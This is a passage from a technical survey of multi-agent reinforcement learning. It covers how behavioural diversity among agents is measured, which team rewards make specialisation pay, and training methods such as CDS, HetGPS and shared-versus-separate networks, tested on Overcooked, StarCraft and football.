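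*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) relies on *population entropy*, which leaves out the subtraction. Population entropy is 1 in both cases, so it can be high even when the agents are identical and act at random.

For deterministic agents, the divergence in a single state equals the entropy of the agents' distribution across actions. Like Balch's measure, it grows when more agents do different things. Two agents taking different actions score 1 bit, and three agents taking three different actions score 1.58. The divergence cannot exceed log₂ of the number of actions. In a game with six actions, eight deterministic agents cannot all act differently in the same state, although they can differ from one another across states.

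Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report both a population's overall diversity score and the smallest divergence between any two of its agents. Their agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One population of eight had an overall score of 0.200, but its two most similar members were only 0.005 apart.

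### Strategies described in words

In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) measure diversity at the level of strategies rather than step-by-step movements. A person watching two cooks would probably describe them at this level, saying that one fetches the onions while the other serves. The PopGen system creates training partners for a cooperating agent. A language model writes a description of each partner's strategy and then turns it into a program that plays the game.

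A second model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. All the embeddings have length 1. Semantic diversity is the average distance between them:

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ √( 2(1 − eₖ · eₗ) ), summed over all pairs of the K descriptions.

The distance is 0 when two embeddings are identical (eₖ · eₗ = 1) and 1 when eₖ · eₗ = 0.5. Because the measure averages over pairs, it can hide duplicates, as SND does.

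Because nonsense can also be diverse, Teiletche and colleagues had a language model grade the descriptions for realism, relevance and specificity, with a maximum total of 15. Descriptions written independently of one another had a diversity of 0.446 and a quality of 14.45. PopGen's method, which generates many candidates and then selects from them, raised diversity to 0.728 but lowered quality to 12.74.

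A larger difficulty is that the score measures the texts, and an agent may not do what its text describes, so two agents can behave alike even when their descriptions are far apart. As a check, a vision-language model compared recordings of the agents with their descriptions. On average, 66 per cent of the recordings matched when the language model had written the agent's program directly, but only 43 per cent did when it had written a reward function from which the agent learned. In one foraging game, the figure for agents trained on a reward function was 13 per cent.

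### Different paths to the same job

SND and the Jensen-Shannon divergence can both be high when two cooks carry onions to the pot in opposite directions round the counter, because the cooks choose different actions in the same places. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) use a similar case to argue that such measures reward trivial variation. Two pairs of cooks divide the work identically and differ only in their routes, so a cook from one pair could join the other without any loss.

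*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares measures of how different an agent's routes are. The agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two routes stay close to the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. People would call the two diagonal routes similar. One version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the maximum score both to the two diagonal routes and to a diagonal route paired with the edge route. A plain distance between actions scored the diagonal pair as more different (2.6) than the mixed pair (1.0). A measure based on how far apart the visited squares are gave the expected order, with 5.7 for the diagonal pair and 11.3 for the mixed pair.

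They also describe a footballer who stands idle far from the ball and outputs random actions. These have no effect on play, but a measure based on actions can count them as a new strategy. Measuring distances between states avoids this, but someone must choose which features of the states to compare. In a kitchen, the two routes would still look different if the measure used the cooks' positions, but might not if it used the positions of the onions and soups.

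Semantic diversity works well for the two cooks as long as the descriptions leave out the route. Sarkar and colleagues instead use the reward from cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. If a pair earns a high reward, they treat the difference between the two agents as unimportant.

Agents can defeat this test when low cross-play reward is a training goal. For example, one cook may learn to put a plate in an odd place and wait. If its partner does not pick the plate up, the cook treats the partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. The cross-play reward is then low even though both cooks would otherwise have followed much the same strategy.

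### Situations that never occur

Balch compares two robots' policies by weighting each input by how often the robots encounter it. Without this weighting, in Balch's example, two foraging robots that differ only in how they react to blue objects would count as different even in an arena that contains none. Using recorded observations gives SND much the same effect, as it does for the Jensen-Shannon divergence if the states come from recorded games.

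Bettini and colleagues calculate SND from recorded observations to avoid ones that are unfamiliar from training. This works less well when agents have specialised, because SND gives every recorded observation to every policy, and when agents have separate networks, an observation that is familiar to one can be new to another. For example, a goalkeeper with its own network may never have stood in front of the opposing goal. Its output there would be largely an accident of training, but would still count towards the team's diversity score.

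Weighting by frequency also understates differences that are rare but decisive. Two robots that behave identically except at a fork in the road, where they are 2 apart, have an average distance of only 0.02 if the fork accounts for one observation in a hundred. The recordings do not show how the agents would differ after an unexpected change, such as the arrival of blue objects.

Semantic diversity does not weight differences in behaviour by how often the situation occurs. If one description says that a cook fetches water when the stove catches fire and another says that the cook keeps chopping, the descriptions count as different even in a game without fires.

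### One policy, different roles

In the corridor experiment, the two robots that shared a network took different roles because they observed different things. SND and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both 0 for such a team. This fits the definition of behavioural diversity used here, but a team that scores 0 can still divide its labour.

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one distance for what agents observe and another for their policies. A semantic measure could rate two robots as different or the same, depending on how their behaviour is described. They could differ if one is described as "goes first" and the other as "gives way", but match if both are described as "gives way when the other robot is closer".

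When agents share a network that takes an agent index as input, the measured distance between them depends on whether the researcher copies the index from one agent to the other. Suppose the network sends robot 1 to the left goal and robot 2 to the right. If both policies receive robot 1's whole input, including its index, both return "left" and the distance is 0. If each robot keeps its own index and only the rest of the observation is the same, one returns "left" and the other "right", so the distance is above 0. The second procedure matches the definition. Bettini and colleagues avoid the choice by applying SND only to teams without parameter sharing.

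## Task-allocation games: which team rewards make specialisation pay

A diversity score measures how differently agents act, but not whether those differences increase their reward. Amir and colleagues study this question for teams that must divide their effort among several tasks. Their measure, the heterogeneity gain, is the best reward a team can earn when its members may specialise minus the best it can earn when they all divide their effort in the same way. The gain depends on how the agents' efforts on each task determine that task's score, and on how the task scores determine the team's reward.

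### Efforts, scores and rewards

There are N agents and M tasks. Agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j, and each agent's efforts are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Effort can stand for many things, such as a share of a budget or closeness to a goal. An inner function T turns the efforts on one task into a score, and an outer function U turns the scores into the team reward:

R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

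Both functions are symmetric, so swapping two agents or two tasks changes nothing. Neither function decreases when an input increases, so agents lose nothing by using their whole budget.

In a homogeneous team, every agent has the same allocation, for example 0.75 to task A and 0.25 to task B. If R_hom is the best reward such a team can reach and R_het is the best that any team can reach, the heterogeneity gain is

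ΔR = R_het − R_hom.

The two functions, T and U, describe what the job requires. If T is the maximum, one committed agent is enough for a task, as in a search for a lost object. If T is the minimum, a task needs every agent. If U is the minimum, the team's reward depends on its lowest-scoring task, and if U is the maximum, one completed task is enough.

### Two agents and two tasks

With an inner maximum and an outer minimum, each task's score is the largest effort either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If both agents put c into task A and 1 − c into task B, the scores are c and 1 − c, so the reward for identical agents is at most 0.5, reached when c = 0.5. Two specialists, one on each task, score 1 on both tasks and get a reward of 1, which is 0.5 more than identical agents can get.

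If the outer function is a maximum instead, both agents can work on task A. The task scores are then 1 and 0, and the team earns 1. No team can earn more, so the gain from specialising is 0.

With an inner mean and an outer minimum, specialisation raises the team reward only when agents cannot divide their effort between tasks. If they can divide it, two agents that each split their effort evenly produce a score of 0.5 on each task. Specialists produce the same scores, and no team can do better because the two scores always add up to 1. If each agent must choose a single task, identical agents leave one task with a score of 0 and get no reward, while specialists still get a reward of 0.5.

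| Inner function | Outer function | Effort | Best identical agents | Best team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Min | Divisible | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Max | Min | Indivisible | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Max | Max | Either | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | Min | Divisible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | Min | Indivisible | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two robots that had to cover two goals faced the reward in the second row.

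### Even and uneven effort

To generalise from these cases, Amir and colleagues use majorization, a way of comparing how unevenly two lists distribute the same total. List x majorizes list y if x's largest entry is at least as large as y's, its two largest entries add up to at least as much as y's two largest, and so on. Equivalently, one can turn x into y by repeatedly moving effort from larger entries to smaller ones. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (0.8, 0.2), which majorizes (0.5, 0.5). Some pairs are not comparable. The largest entry of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is greater than that of (0.5, 0.5, 0), but its two largest entries add up to less.

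A symmetric function is Schur-convex if making a list more uneven never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if making a list more uneven never raises it. Either property is strict if the value always changes unless the two lists contain the same entries in a different order. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex: it is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave, with values of 1 and 1.41 for the same lists. The plain sum is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave, because making a list more uneven doesn't change its total. More generally, a sum of g(x) over the entries is Schur-convex when g is convex and Schur-concave when g is concave.

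### Three theorems

All three theorems assume at least two agents, at least two tasks and divisible effort.

Theorem 3.1 applies when the inner functions are strictly Schur-convex and the team reward rises whenever any task score rises. In that case, either the gain is positive, or identical agents can reach their best reward only by all working on a single task.

The proof starts with identical agents that spread their effort across tasks, then redistributes that effort without changing the total on any task. If three agents each give 0.5 to task A and 0.5 to task B, each task receives 1.5. The totals stay the same if one agent works only on A, another works only on B, and the third still splits its effort. The efforts on A are now 1, 0 and 0.5, which are more uneven than before, so the score for A rises. The score for B rises for the same reason.

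If identical agents do best by all working on one task, having them specialise in different tasks may not raise the team reward. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort among tasks, and each task's score is the sum of the agents' squared efforts on it. If the team reward is the sum of the scores, two agents on the same task earn 2, the maximum, because each agent can contribute at most 1. But if the team reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores, two identical agents earn √2, or about 1.41, however they divide their effort, while two agents specialising in different tasks earn 2.

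*Theorem 3.2* shows that the gain is 0 in the opposite case, where the inner functions are Schur-concave. Giving every agent in any team the average of the members' allocations keeps the total effort on each task the same but spreads it evenly, so neither the task scores nor the team reward falls. Identical agents can therefore match any team of specialists.

This applies to a version of the Colonel Blotto game in which several commanders distribute troops over battlefields against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Winning a battlefield depends only on the total number of troops the team sends there, not on which commanders send them. If troops under different commanders fought less well together, it would help to draw each battlefield's troops from a single commander, and the team could gain from specialisation.

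*Theorem 3.3* assumes that scores are never negative, that a task nobody works on scores 0, and that the scores always add up to the same constant C. Under these assumptions, if the outer function U is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is 0, because the best possible set of scores gives all of C to one task, and identical agents can produce it by all working on that task.

With three or more tasks, the total can be constant only if the score for two combined amounts of effort equals the sum of their separate scores. The inner function must then be a multiple of total effort, a case Theorem 3.2 already covers. As a rule of thumb for other rewards, Amir and colleagues expect specialisation to increase the team's reward when the inner function is convex, so that concentrating effort on a task helps, and the outer function is concave, so that neglecting a task hurts.

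### Minimum, mean and maximum

The minimum, mean and maximum are easy to interpret, but Theorem 3.1 does not strictly cover their most interesting combinations. An outer minimum does not rise when a score other than the lowest rises, and an inner maximum is unaffected by differences among the smaller efforts. Amir and colleagues therefore worked out all nine combinations separately. The table gives the gains for teams with at least as many agents as tasks.

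| Outer function | Effort | Inner min | Inner mean | Inner max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | Divisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Min | Indivisible | 0 | ⌊N/M⌋/N | 1 |
| Mean | Divisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Mean | Indivisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Max | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The symbol ⌊N/M⌋ means N/M rounded down. If 11 agents each choose one of two tasks, the most even division is six and five, so the task with fewer agents receives a mean effort of 5/11. Identical agents would all choose the same task, and the other would receive no effort.

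Teams with fewer agents than tasks gain less from specialisation. Suppose two agents can divide their effort among three tasks, each task's score is the largest effort any one agent gives it (an inner maximum), and the team's reward is the lowest task score (an outer minimum). If the agents specialise, one of them has to cover two tasks and can give each only half its effort, so the team earns 0.5. Identical agents earn 1/3, so the gain is 1/6 rather than the 2/3 the formula would give.

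Specialisation can increase the team reward when agents cannot divide their effort among tasks, even if the inner function does not reward concentration. In level-based foraging, a common MARL benchmark, agents collect an item when enough of them stand on its square. Suppose six equally skilled agents face three items that each need two agents. If all six move to the same square, they collect one item, whereas three pairs collect all three. If each agent could divide itself equally among the squares, agents behaving identically would also collect all three, because only the number of agents on a square matters.

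### Identical agents that toss coins

The heterogeneity gain compares specialists with agents that all make the same fixed choice. But identical agents can sometimes recover half of the gain by tossing coins, as with the two robots and two goals. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One self-driving taxi should take passengers home and another should take passengers to work. The team earns 1 if both taxis make the same trip and 2 if they make different trips, so it earns 1.5 on average if each taxi tosses a fair coin.

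If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other cannot raise the expected reward by changing its own behaviour. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if no small change to a shared strategy improves the reward, then no agent can improve it by changing alone. The two taxis can do better by changing together, so that one becomes more likely to choose home and the other work. They cannot do this with a shared policy unless it receives an agent index or observations that distinguish them.

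Specialisation can bring a gain that is too small to be worth pursuing. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, so specialists do only slightly better than robots that all choose a. Identical robots that tried for the higher reward by each choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise would succeed only 39 per cent of the time, so they should all choose a.

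### Tests with learning agents

Amir and colleagues tested whether the table's results hold for teams that had to learn their allocations. They measured the gain as the reward of a team with separate networks minus that of a team with a shared network.

The first test was a one-step game with four agents, four tasks and nothing to observe. Training lasted 12 million steps, with nine runs for each reward. In *Multi-goal-capture*, two agents move towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal relative to the other. An agent 1 metre from goal A and 3 metres from goal B has an effort of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. In *2v2 Tag*, two chasers pursue two escapees among obstacles, and the escapees follow fixed rules. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 0 until it catches that escapee and 1 afterwards. These two tests had 30 million steps of training and nine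 runs each.

| Outer, inner | One-step game, indivisible | One-step game, divisible | Multi-goal-capture | 2v2 Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min, max | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| Mean, max | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 |
| Min, mean | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| Max, min | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 ± 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| Max, max | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

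The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs, and reward scales differ between the games. In the one-step game with indivisible effort, every gain equals the calculated value. With divisible effort, the two large gains fall slightly short of the calculated 0.75. The gain of exactly 1 means that the shared network earned nothing under that reward. Agents choosing tasks at random would sometimes have covered all four, so the researchers probably scored the policies without random action selection.

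In the two games with movement, the theory predicts which rewards produce a gain better than it predicts the size of the gain. The Tag result for an outer mean and inner maximum supports the theory only weakly, because the spread across runs is four times the average gain. The inner mean produced a clear gain in Tag but none in Multi-goal-capture, as the theory predicts, because closeness to a goal is divisible, unlike a catch.

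Under the outer minimum and inner maximum, agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals in Multi-goal-capture. Agents with separate networks took one goal each, on paths that diverged more sharply than direct routes would. Amir and colleagues argue that separate networks gain less under the outer mean because many shared policies do about equally well, so a shared network easily finds a good one. Under the outer minimum, the midpoint is the only good choice, and shared networks seldom reached it. Part of the gain measured there therefore comes from the shared network failing to find its best policy.

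The reward in the football drill only partly fits the theory. One of two learning agents should take the ball towards the goal while the other blocks a defender that follows fixed rules. The researchers added a task-allocation reward, based on closeness to the ball and to the defender, to the drill's usual reward for moving the ball forward and keeping the defender away from it. Over six runs, the gain from separate networks was 1.76 ± 0.72 with an outer minimum and inner maximum, and 1.18 ± 0.11 with an outer mean and inner maximum. It was 0.01 ± 0.07 when both functions were means and −0.08 ± 0.73 when both were minimums. The drill was the same each time, so football alone did not give separate networks an advantage.

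### Negative gains

The heterogeneity gain cannot be below 0 by definition, so negative measurements reflect a failure to learn. The measurements furthest below 0 came from bigger teams. In the one-step game with eight agents and eight indivisible tasks, the team reward with an outer maximum and inner minimum is 1 if all eight agents choose the same task and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate networks scored 0.75 less on average than agents with a shared network, so their average reward was at most 0.25.

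Eight agents that choose at random all pick the same task about once in two million games. Separate networks have to settle on the same choice independently, as in the Synchronisation Game of Tessera and colleagues. Amir and colleagues report that longer training brings the negative gains back towards 0.

In a larger version of Tag, with eight chasers and three escapees, separate networks gained 1.24 ± 0.62 under the outer minimum and inner maximum. Under one of the rewards for which the theory predicts no gain, they finished 3.71 ± 2.49 behind. For an engineer with a fixed training budget, the loss from using separate networks with the wrong reward can therefore exceed the gain from using them with the right one.

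### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also reversed the procedure. Instead of choosing a reward and measuring the gain, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS) looks for the reward settings that make the gain as large as possible. It repeats these steps:

1. Run a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network under the current settings.
2. Subtract the shared network's reward from that of the separate networks.
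3. Calculate how a small change in each setting would alter this difference, and adjust the settings to increase it.
4. Train both teams further, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third step requires a differentiable simulator, which lets the algorithm calculate how a small change in the settings affects the final reward. Reversing the adjustment makes HetGPS search for settings under which a shared network is sufficient.

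In Multi-goal-capture, the inner and outer functions were weighted averages of their inputs, and each had its own temperature, which set the weights. At temperature 0, all inputs have equal weight. Higher temperatures move the average towards the largest input, and negative temperatures move it towards the smallest. With two agents, two tasks and an outer temperature of 0 or below, the calculated gain is at least 0.23 when the inner temperature is 1 and at least 0.49 when it is 5. The largest possible gain is 0.5.

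Both temperatures began at 0. Over 90 million steps and 13 runs, HetGPS raised the inner temperature and lowered the outer one, moving towards the combination of inner maximum and outer minimum. A second family of functions, which add up powers of the inputs, produced the same pattern. Three further runs started from the least favourable side, with an inner temperature of −5 and an outer temperature of 5. After 100 million steps, the inner temperature averaged 23 and the outer −17.

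These results support the theory, but the search varied only two parameters, and both controlled the property that the theory identifies as decisive. HetGPS therefore could not have found a different source of gain, such as the layout of the environment. Because it maximises the difference between two learning teams, it could also select rewards that are merely hard for a shared network to learn. Amir and colleagues give no guarantee that the search converges, and they have not tested versions for non-differentiable simulators.

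### When agents can sense each other

The theory compares how agents divide their effort, while the experiments compare separate networks with a shared one. The two comparisons agree only if agents with a shared network cannot take different roles, which is true in the one-step game because the agents have nothing to observe.

Amir and colleagues returned to Multi-goal-capture with an outer minimum and inner maximum, the reward that had produced the largest gain there, and gave the agents a sensor that detects teammates within a certain radius. As the radius increased in stages from 0 to 0.35, the measured gain shrank and finally disappeared, because agents with the same network could now sense each other and head for different goals. The researchers ran this experiment only four times per setting, but the effect agrees with earlier work.

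The agents still earned more by splitting up to cover both goals than by meeting in the middle, but they no longer needed separate networks to divide the labour.

Observations help a shared network only if they reflect the relevant difference between the robots. In a simulation by Bettini and colleagues, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small one. The shared network never succeeded, because a robot's size did not affect anything it observed. In another version, the robots were the same size but the bar was heavier on one side, which affected their velocities. The shared network learned this task perfectly, but when the researchers added noise of 0.2 to the observations during training, its success rate fell below 40 per cent, while that of separate networks stayed above 80 per cent.

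### Limits of the reward-based account

The results assume that agents are interchangeable and that extra effort never lowers the team's reward. If one robot can fly and another can lift heavy loads, specialisation may help under almost any reward. Some jobs, such as several robots handling one object, may not divide into separate efforts. The gain is the difference in reward between the best possible policies, and Amir and colleagues leave open when a learning algorithm will find them.

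In many sparsely connected groups of cells, complete specialisation can evolve even with diminishing returns, according to *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*. The paper supports biologists' conventional view that specialisation requires accelerating returns, where each additional unit of investment brings more than the last, for groups in which all the cells interact equally. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* treats accelerating returns as one of three routes to division of labour. A symmetric inner function resembles the fully connected case, so convexity may matter less for robots that can help only their neighbours.

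Amir and colleagues name the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions change its state, as a main open question. A narrow passage or a shared tool can make specialisation worthwhile without any change in the reward. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied this in the cooking game Overcooked. They varied the kitchens and recipes, but the two agents always earned a shared reward for delivering soup.

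Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives how much faster a job runs on several processors when part of it cannot run in parallel. The same rule can be applied to agents sharing a task. Suppose two agents are making soup, and cooking in a pot is 40 per cent of the work. With two pots, two generalists who each make their own soup work twice as fast as one. With one pot, they can do only the other 60 per cent in parallel, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.6/2 + 0.4) = 1.43. The lower the speed-up, the more the agents should specialise, for instance with one fetching onions while the other serves.

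Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents and compared how often each agent performed actions such as placing onions or serving soup. In the best runs from 3,200 varied kitchens, the correlation between the predicted speed-up and specialisation was −0.49. In a controlled experiment with kitchens of equal size, it was −0.67, and the prediction correctly classified 91 per cent of test cases as specialist or generalist. Pots and bottlenecks therefore influence how agents divide their work when the reward stays the same. The researchers did not compare each pair with the best team of the opposite type, so the experiment does not measure a heterogeneity gain.

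Specialisation was also more common when the agents had more situations to learn about, even where the theory favoured generalists. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a specialist's role is easier to learn because it involves fewer routes and actions. Agents may therefore specialise because training is difficult, even when two generalists would deliver more soup.

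## StarCraft, football and herding tasks: training methods that push agents apart

Agents that share a network may never learn to specialise, even when a task rewards specialists. Researchers have therefore designed training methods that encourage agents to behave differently, usually by rewarding them for differing or by having them share only part of the network. These methods don't set the level of diversity, unlike DiCo, which holds it at a chosen value.

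Most of the tests use two benchmarks. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against units run by the game, on maps graded easy, hard or super hard. In Google Research Football, agents control the attacking players and face opponents that follow fixed rules. Each player has 19 actions, including shooting, passing and running in eight directions.

### A bonus for recognisable behaviour

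Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CDS, which pays a team when its agents' trajectories reveal which agent produced them. A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions. CDS aims to maximise the mutual information between trajectory and identity:

I(trajectory; id) = H(trajectory) − H(trajectory | id)

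The first term is large when trajectories vary across the team, and the second is small when each agent's own trajectories are predictable. For two agents the maximum is 1 bit, at which an observer could always identify the agent from its trajectory. If both agents behave the same way, the value is 0, however random their behaviour.

To turn this into a reward for single steps, Li and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product over its steps. The mutual information then becomes the average of a sum of three kinds of term, where τ is the agent's history so far:

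- for the first observation, log [ p(o₀ | id) / p(o₀) ]
- for each action, log [ p(a | τ, id) / p(a | τ) ]
- for each following observation, log [ p(o′ | τ, a, id) / p(o′ | τ, a) ]

The environment determines the first observation, so they drop that term. The other two become the bonus:

bonus = β₂ · KL( softmax(β₁Q) ‖ p(a | τ) ) + β₁ log q(o′ | τ, a, id) − log q(o′ | τ, a)

The first part compares the agents' actions. Each agent estimates a value Q for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value. Probabilities based on that choice would show only which action ranked highest, so CDS applies a softmax to the values, which gives every action a probability that rises with its value. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far each agent's distribution is from the average over all agents. If one of two agents goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with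 probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 and each agent's divergence from it is 0.53 bits. Averaged over the agents, this part is in effect the Jensen-Shannon divergence, used here as a reward instead of a measurement.

The second part of the bonus uses two neural networks to predict an agent's next observation, one with the agent's identity as an input and one without. The team receives a larger reward when knowing the identity improves the prediction, for example because one player is usually near the goal and another near the touchline. Setting β₁ to 0 removes identity from the bonus, which then rewards only varied trajectories, regardless of which agent produces them.

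The team trains on the task reward plus β times the bonus, averaged over agents. An agent's value function is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

Qᵢ = Q_shared + Q_own,ᵢ

A penalty proportional to the absolute size of the agents' own values pulls those values towards zero, so agents rely on the shared part unless the benefit of differing outweighs the penalty. In a small foraging task, agents used their own parts mainly to reach different rooms and the shared part to search them.

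CDS departs from the bonus's derivation by calculating the average policy as if every agent were equally likely to have had the same history. If players always start in different places, for example, the first observation already identifies them, so the mutual information is at its maximum before anyone moves. Because of its assumption, CDS still rewards them for acting differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, but when they tried estimating identity from the history on one StarCraft map, the results were worse. In practice, the action part of the bonus compares what different agents would do in the same situation, as SND does.

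### Results on football and StarCraft

Li and colleagues tested CDS on three football attacks, one of which used the full pitch. The team was rewarded only at the end of play, with 100 for scoring and −1 otherwise. Over five runs, CDS outperformed two standard methods, QMIX and QPLEX, and two earlier diversity methods, MAVEN and EOI, in all three attacks. In StarCraft, it beat the same four methods on four super hard maps but was roughly level with them on two hard ones. Li and colleagues suggest that agents need to behave uniformly on the hard maps.

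On the StarCraft map corridor, six agents face 24 enemies and lose if they attack together. The trained team sent one agent to draw most of the enemies away. That agent died, but meanwhile the others killed the small group that remained. Another agent then repeated the tactic.

To find out which parts of CDS mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Hard football counter-attack | Corridor |
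|---|---|---|
| Action part of the bonus | Smallest loss among the parts of the bonus | Smallest loss |
| Identity, leaving a reward for variety alone | Noticeable loss | Fell to about QPLEX's level |
| Penalty on the agents' own values | Fell to about MAVEN's level | Fell to about QPLEX's level |
| Agents' own values, replaced by an agent index | Fell below QPLEX | Acceptable results |

The second row suggests that exploration alone does not explain the gains on corridor. A bonus for surprising observations also makes agents explore, and Li and colleagues suspect that their two prediction networks bring some of the advantages of curiosity-driven learning. But if exploration were enough, a reward for variety should have kept most of the gains, and it did not.

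The researchers concluded from the third row that unlimited diversity harms cooperation. The result fits that conclusion, but without the penalty, agents also share less of what they learn, so they may have learned more slowly.

### Paying for useless differences

A diversity bonus changes the team's objective. Suppose two robots receive a reward of 1 if both go to the better of two goals and 0.95 if they split up. A bonus of 1 bit for always acting differently, with a weight β of 0.1, raises the total for splitting up to 1.05. The robots then maximise their total by splitting up, even though this lowers their task reward. With β at 0.01, the total for splitting up is 0.96, so they stay together.

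Agents can also earn the bonus by differing in ways unrelated to the task, as when a footballer stands idle far from the ball. Only the task reward can discourage this. When goals are rare, that reward gives little guidance, so the bonus may have the most influence when the agents know least about which differences are useful.

The right weight therefore depends on the task. Li and colleagues tuned β separately for several StarCraft maps, from 0.1 on corridor down to 0.01 on one of the hard maps where CDS had no clear advantage. Researchers using CDS don't have to choose an amount of diversity, but they still have to find out how strongly to encourage it.

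### Retests without a bonus

Two later studies compared CDS with PPO, which adjusts the agents' action probabilities directly and was given no diversity bonus. In the table below, the first three columns of results are average success rates from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*. The last three are median win rates from Fu and colleagues, who tested two versions of CDS. The table shows the better one. All figures are percentages from six runs.

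| Football scenario | PPO, shared network | QMIX | CDS | PPO, shared with index | PPO, separate networks | CDS, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 88 | 8 | 77 | 91 | 90 | 84 |
| Counter-attack, easy | 88 | 16 | 63 | 80 | 92 | 43 |
| Counter-attack, hard | 77 | 3 | 58 | 68 | 68 | 35 |
| Corner | 66 | 16 | 4 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Pass and shoot | 95 | 8 | 94 | 43 | 53 | 87 |
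| Run, pass and shoot | 77 | 8 | 62 | 67 | 79 | 75 |

In the first comparison, CDS beat QMIX by a wide margin in every scenario except corners, but PPO with a shared network matched or beat CDS in all of them. In the second, the better version of PPO won five of the six scenarios. The exception was pass and shoot, where PPO scored 95 in one comparison and at most 53 in the other, so the results depend heavily on details of the set-up. The comparisons also share researchers and code, so they are not independent.

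These results weaken the case that football attacks need a diversity bonus, but they do not repeat the original test. Both comparisons used a dense reward, which agents also receive for progress before a goal. The original CDS results came from a setting with a reward only at the end of play, where exploration is harder and a bonus can help more.

Part of CDS's advantage over QMIX and QPLEX may come from a weakness in value decomposition, which both algorithms use. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and another network combines these estimates into a team value. The method requires the team's best combination of actions to consist of each agent's own best action. Fu and colleagues prove that such methods cannot represent the payoffs of the game with two robots and two goals. If the first robot values left above right, the combination "right, left" cannot count as one of the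 best, although it earns the full reward. If neither robot has a preference, all four combinations count as equally good, including the two that earn nothing.

The proof holds for both shared and separate networks. On the one-lane bridge, QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. Even a shared policy without an index did better, reaching −0.64, when trained by adjusting action probabilities. CDS is built on QPLEX, so its bonus and separate parts may help overcome a difficulty that PPO does not have.

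In StarCraft too, an agent index was enough to win consistently on maps that had seemed to need a special method. On the four super hard maps where CDS had beaten its rivals, PPO with a shared network won between 84 and 100 per cent of games with the index and between 42 and 93 per cent without it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO* also compared PPO with RODE, a method that learns roles. With the same amount of training experience, PPO did as well or better on 10 of 14 maps. On corridor, PPO won 94 per cent of games and RODE won 66, but on another super hard map PPO won 75 per cent and RODE won 97.

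Teams can sometimes win without the most elaborate division of labour. Fu and colleagues also trained agents that choose in turn, each knowing what the agents before it have chosen. On a map with three agents and five enemies, these agents spread out to different corners, so that each faced only one or two enemies. Agents that chose independently never did this, but those with a shared network and an index still won 100 per cent of games on that map.

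### Other ways to separate agents

Some methods change the reward, and others change what the agents share. Amir and colleagues survey many of them, as does *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024).

| Method | How it makes agents differ |
|---|---|
| ROMA | Each agent's policy depends on a learned role, which the method infers from the agent's own history |
| EOI | Each agent has its own learning objective, which rewards it for being identifiable |
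| MAVEN | A latent variable, shared by the team, leads it to explore different joint strategies |
| Selective Parameter Sharing | The method groups agents by their early experience and trains one network per group |
| Kaleidoscope | All agents share one set of weights, but each switches off different ones |
| HyperMARL | One network generates the weights of each agent's policy |

MAVEN differs from the rest because it mainly varies the strategies a team tries, rather than the behaviour of teammates relative to each other. Selective Parameter Sharing, by Christianos and colleagues (2021), suits teams with a few clear types of agent, but it assigns agents to groups early in training and does not regroup them if their needs change later.

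Kaleidoscope keeps adjusting which network weights agents share. An agent uses a weight only if the weight's absolute value exceeds a threshold learned for that agent and that weight. For example, a weight of 0.3 is active for an agent with a threshold of 0.2 but not for one with a threshold of 0.4. An added term in the training objective rewards agents for switching off different weights. The method also periodically resets some of the weights that no agent uses.

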